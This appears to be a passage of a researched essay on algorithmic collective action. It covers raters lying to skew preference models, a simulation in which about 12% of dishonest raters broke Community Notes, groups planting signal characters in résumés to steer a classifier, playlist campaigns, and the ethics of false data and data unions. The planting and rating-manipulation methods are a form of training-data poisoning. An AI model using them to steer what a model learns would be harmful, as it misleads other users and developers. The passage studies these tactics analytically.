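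Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a way to reduce what raters can gain by lying: estimate each rater's preferences separately and use the median for each feature of an answer. Suppose five raters rate the importance of warmth as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims 100 instead, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. With enough raters and data, the method approaches the best result, and raters gain little by lying. It requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently and that the raters represent the population. One person posing as three of the five raters could still control the median.

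The median also limits the influence of honest minorities. If one rater in five belongs to a group that an answer seriously harms, their ratings of 100 may be accurate, but the method treats those ratings the same as exaggerated ones.

Community Notes, the system the social network X uses to correct misleading posts, has the same difficulty. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's, and an algorithm like those in film recommenders looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

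The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions. This worked while bad raters were fairly uncommon, but once they made up around 12% of raters, they shifted the decisions themselves and no longer stood out. Even in the realistic simulations where everyone was honest, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished.

Even sincere feedback can be unsafe to train on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. The praise was probably genuine, but a developer would not want to train on it.

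A company can take corrections through vetted channels, such as independent audits, user panels and published preference data, and give open ratings little weight. A random panel prevents a group from gaining influence by rating more often. If 1% of users rate ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 9% of open ratings, but they would fill only about ten places on a panel of 1,000. Published preference data would let outside researchers train a reward model with and without a group's ratings and measure the difference. An audit can also question the objective itself, as Twitter's users did when they pointed out that its image cropping seemed biased.

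These channels make it easier to tell correction from corruption, but each has a weakness. Panel members can share a bias. Published data would help attackers estimate how many ratings they need to outweigh. The company usually decides whom to consult and whether to act on what they find. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's expert testers were a better source of warning than its users' ratings, but the company followed the ratings. Vetting would have prevented that release only if the testers had been able to block it.

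## Who gains and who pays when groups act?

Most experiments so far have studied one collective at a time. On a real platform, several fan groups, a company's critics and its workers might all change their data at once without knowing about each other. Their campaigns can help or cancel one another, and may leave people who never joined any of them worse off.

### Two collectives in the same data

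In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Each simulated group tried to make the model predict one of ten jobs. Its members inserted a chosen character into their résumés and changed their label to that job. A group succeeded when the model ranked the group's job first for test résumés containing its character.

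Neither group lost much when both wanted the same job and used different characters. Both did worse if they used the same character for different jobs. In the worst cases, a group that succeeded almost every time on its own succeeded only about a quarter of the time alongside a rival.

Groups could also clash by accident. In one test, two groups wanted different jobs and used different characters, neither of which appeared in the ordinary résumés. They still interfered with each other, and one group had to be nearly twice as large as the other to succeed. The probable cause was the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. It treated the two characters as identical, so both groups had planted the same signal. Two characters that occasionally appeared in ordinary résumés did not cause this conflict.

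The researchers also tested a film recommender trained on MovieLens 100K. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 users gave ten films the highest or lowest possible rating, to move them into or out of other users' top ten. Two groups promoting films helped each other, as did two groups demoting films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when the researchers drew them from users with very different tastes. Each group targeted films its own members rated highly, so the two lists may have overlapped, which could explain both results.

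### Allies, neutral groups and rivals

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* extends the 2023 theory to any number of groups. If the learner is optimal and members control their labels, the success of collective *c* satisfies:

*S*_c ≥ 1 − ((1 − ᾱ)/α_c) · ξ_c · Δ_c − ((ᾱ − α_c − β_c)/α_c) · ξ

Here ᾱ is the share of data that all the collectives control together, α_c is this collective's share, and β_c is the share of other collectives that want the same label. The first penalty is the resistance from ordinary data. The second comes from rival collectives and grows with their size and with ξ, the largest fraction of any other group's data that contains this collective's signal.

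In this bound, allies cause no penalty but don't help either. Battiloro and colleagues corrected that in their 2026 framework, which compares the support for each label directly. For a kind of record *x* that contains the signal, the collective can expect to get its label if:

α_c · *p*_c(*x*) − Σ α_d · Δ_d(*x*) − α₀ · Δ₀(*x*) > ε/(1 − ε) + *m*

The first term is the collective's own support, where *p*_c(*x*) is the fraction of its altered data that looks like *x*. The sum covers every other collective *d*, and Δ_d(*x*) is the strongest competing label's lead over the collective's label in *d*'s data. This lead is negative for an ally, zero for a group that uses a different signal, and positive for a rival. The third term is the same lead in ordinary data, ε is the learner's distance from optimal, and *m* is a margin for sampling error.

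Suppose four groups each control 1% of the data, and every member of a group submits the same kind of record. The table ignores sampling error and assumes an optimal learner. The lead in ordinary data is measured as a share of all data.

| How the groups relate | Ordinary data leads by 0.5% | Ordinary data leads by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal, same label | All succeed | All succeed |
| Different signals | All succeed | None succeeds |
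| Same signal, different labels | At most one succeeds | None succeeds |

Groups with the same goal have a combined 4%, so together they can overcome a lead that none could overcome alone. Groups that use different signals each have only their own 1%. Groups that attach different labels to the same signal can't all succeed, because the model gives each kind of record one label.

Battiloro and colleagues invented records in which neighbourhoods ask a city for one of four climate measures, such as more shade or better drainage. Four collectives together controlled 40% of the 500,000 records and planted the same signal. Their guaranteed success averaged about 97% when they were similar in size and wanted the same measure, but close to zero when they were similar in size and wanted different measures. When they agreed but one was far larger than the rest, the average was only about 25%, because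 the three small groups had too little data to guarantee anything for themselves.

These figures are guarantees calculated from the formula. The researchers also trained classifiers on invented records and on US census data from 877,909 people, with two collectives controlling 30% of the data. Decision-tree models always met or exceeded the guarantee. Logistic regression, a simpler method, fell short in 2 of 60 tests, both on invented data. But in roughly a quarter of the set-ups, the formula guaranteed nothing, so any result would have met it.

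A group can calculate its guarantee only if it knows something about the other groups. Otherwise, it has to assume the worst or guess. The researchers suggest that the platform or a trusted third party could publish the total amount of conflict without revealing each group's plans.

How well the groups do overall also depends on how success is measured. Suppose a collective with 9% of the data succeeds 90% of the time and another with 1% succeeds 10% of the time. Their average success rate, weighted by size, is 82%, even though the smaller group rarely succeeds. A measure based on the worst-off group gives 10%.

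### Why people might not join

Free-riding occurs when people enjoy the result of a campaign but leave the effort to others. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes the problem in a team that shares its output equally:

member's payoff = *Q*/*n* − *c* · *a*

Here *Q* is the team's total output, *n* is the number of members, *a* is one member's effort and *c* is the cost of each unit of effort. If an hour of work costs a member $5 and adds $20 to the output, her share of the $20 is $10 in a team of two but only $2 in a team of ten. A selfish member would therefore stop working once the team grew so large that her share fell below $5.

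*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that free-riding is worse in large groups, which are also harder to organise. When fans campaign for an artist, they don't each get a smaller share of the artist's success as more fans join. But one fan's playlist makes almost no difference in a large campaign, so she has little reason to edit it. A collective large enough to be effective can therefore be harder to build.

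Making participation less burdensome should help. In the earlier example from Hardt and colleagues' model, where outsiders got 80% of the benefit, a tenfold cut in the burden of joining would lower the success needed to make joining worthwhile from 50% to 5%. Adding one song to a playlist takes little effort, but deleting a long viewing history is more burdensome because the striker loses personalised recommendations.

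Limiting the benefit to members also helps. If nonmembers got nothing, the threshold would fall from 50% to 10%, even at the original cost. Couriers who hold out for higher pay when drivers are scarce keep the gain for themselves, but a strike for better privacy terms would normally benefit every user.

These are predictions, and the experiments with résumés and playlists can't confirm them because they used simulated participants. Research on other kinds of collective action is mixed on whether publicity helps. *Out of Site* (2019), which presents a tool for online boycotts, notes that visible progress tends to encourage people, but seeing very few participants at the start can put them off. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) cites one study in which people in Russian cities protested more when they got their news from the same platform, and another in which people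 who knew that others would take part were more tempted to stay away. An organiser might do best to recruit a committed core before publishing participation numbers.

### Costs for people outside the group

A false traffic jam moves cars to other roads without reducing their number. In a test on the Technion campus, Waze's new route took a minute longer than the old one. If a false jam on a residential street sent 300 drivers an hour on a similar detour, they would lose a combined five hours for every hour it lasted, and people on the other road would get 300 extra cars an hour. Nobody has measured these effects for a real campaign.

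If people on both roads faked jams, their efforts could cancel out. Adding five minutes to both routes on the map leaves the same route looking faster, so traffic doesn't shift, but every driver sees the wrong travel time.

When fans promoted a song in the playlist simulation, the losses to other artists were small and widely spread. That limits the harm to any one artist, but it also means nobody is likely to notice or complain.

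A data strike is fairer in this respect because the strikers bear most of the harm themselves, though it may also hurt people who share their tastes but don't support the cause. Ride-hailing drivers who switched off their apps together passed the cost directly to passengers.

### When is misleading a system justified?

Karan and colleagues object to security researchers treating such campaigns as attacks, because this assumes the system is good for everyone and worth defending, when it may be biased or work against its users. They don't claim all collective action is beneficial, and they acknowledge that people with worse aims could use their findings.

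The objection that these campaigns rely on false data doesn't apply to many of them. A striker who deletes her ratings says nothing false, and neither does a courier who declines a badly paid order or a patient who stops playing down her pain. A false crash report is different because drivers may act on it.

False data can also help people other than those who supply it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that serves a minority badly. Users in the majority overrate an item that mainly the minority likes, so that the recommender shows it to the people who want it. Under certain conditions, including enough real demand for the item, users as a whole are better off. The ratings are still false and could mislead someone deciding what to watch if the site displays them. But this campaign is hard to condemn as strongly as a seller's fake reviews.

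It also matters whether the participants are real people, since a thousand simulated phones may represent the wishes of only one person. But real people can be selfish too. If residents of a wealthy street diverted its traffic past a school, the result would be unfair to the children however many residents took part.

Harm to outsiders is therefore a stronger objection than falsehood alone. Someone who joins a data strike accepts worse recommendations, but when residents mislead a navigation app to divert cars, people on the next street never agreed to take the traffic. The campaign's supporters might reply that the system was already harming them without their consent. That is a good reason to shift an unfair burden only if the people who receive it are better able to bear it.

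Finally, a false input is harder to justify when an honest remedy exists. For example, a town that can install speed bumps doesn't need to report fake crashes. Neighbours in Wingate, North Carolina, had a stronger case for drastic action because they had repeatedly reported a dangerous route without success. Even then, a false report would have to work to be justified, because otherwise it would mislead drivers without helping residents.

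On these grounds, a data strike or a truthful change to one's own records is the easiest kind of campaign to defend, and falsely reporting a road closure is the hardest, because strangers rely on the report and may end up on unsafe roads.

### Bargaining instead of striking

A group might avoid much of this harm by using the threat of a strike to negotiate with the company. Suppose a strike would cost the company $10 million and cost the members $1 million in lost service. If the company believed the threat, it would be better off accepting any demand that cost it less than $10 million, and the members would keep the service without striking.

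*Data Unions*, a student note in the California Law Review, proposes democratically controlled organisations that would pool people's data and negotiate how platforms may use it. The note argues that individual consent doesn't give people this power. Users can't negotiate the long standard contracts they accept, and one person's data is worth too little for a platform to care about losing it.

Individual consent also fails to protect other people, because data that one person agrees to share can help expose someone else. The note draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data is valuable mainly because information about some people supports predictions about others like them. For example, US immigration agencies bought location data collected by phone apps and used it to find and arrest undocumented immigrants near the Mexican border.

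Unlike many earlier proposals, the note argues against unions seeking payment for data, because payment would encourage people to hand over more data and so reduce their autonomy. This concern is serious, but giving up payment makes free-riding harder to prevent. A union can limit payments to its members, whereas a ban on selling location data would probably protect everyone.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, focus more on payment. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They argue that AI makes this worse by helping companies with money and computing power extract more value from public information, while the people who produce it earn too little to continue. They propose that journalists, researchers and ordinary users appoint trusted intermediaries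 to hold their data and negotiate its use. A deal could cover payment, limits on what a company builds, and reports on how it uses the data.

Existing data deals support the claim that individuals have little bargaining power. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the people who created the data. In the others, the money went to intermediaries such as Reddit and News Corp. Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde, however, won a 25% share of the revenue through their union.

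Unions have also won limits on the use of AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce writers' pay or credit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. But these unions represent workers who can stop making films and television, so their success is weaker evidence that a union could win similar terms if its members can withhold only clicks and ratings.

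Competition law may be the first obstacle, because independent producers who agree on terms for selling their data might look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission to issue a "safe harbor", a rule stating which kinds of joint bargaining are legal. They admit that the producers' side could also become too powerful and form a "labor cartel". A regulator would have to protect small contributors without letting a few large publishers fix prices.

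Platform workers already have some legal support. Spain's Riders Law requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The European Union's Platform Work Directive adds rules on human oversight and consultation. These laws would help couriers negotiate over how an app assigns jobs, but they don't provide collective representation for consumers, such as the users of a film site.

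A data union would also need to know what its data is worth. Vincent and colleagues call for better ways to estimate how much particular data improves a model, and for systems that store data securely and track where it came from. Without these, members can't tell whether an offer is fair. The company can privately test the effect of losing their data, so it may know that a threatened strike would do little damage.

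The union would also have to control enough of the data supply. As with the simulated film strikes and the websites that blocked crawlers, losing data may have little effect on a company that can replace it from other sources. A union of medical specialists or fans of an unusual genre might therefore have more bargaining power than a much larger union of typical users.

Democratic control also takes effort. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and Fischbacher (2026) studied groups that voted on how to share the return from a common fund. When voting had a cost, more people abstained and relied on others to maintain the system, and their impressions of how democratic the group was matched people's actual behavior less closely. A data union could face the same problem if its members had little to gain individually from reading proposals and voting. A small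 active minority might then decide what the union demanded for everyone else.
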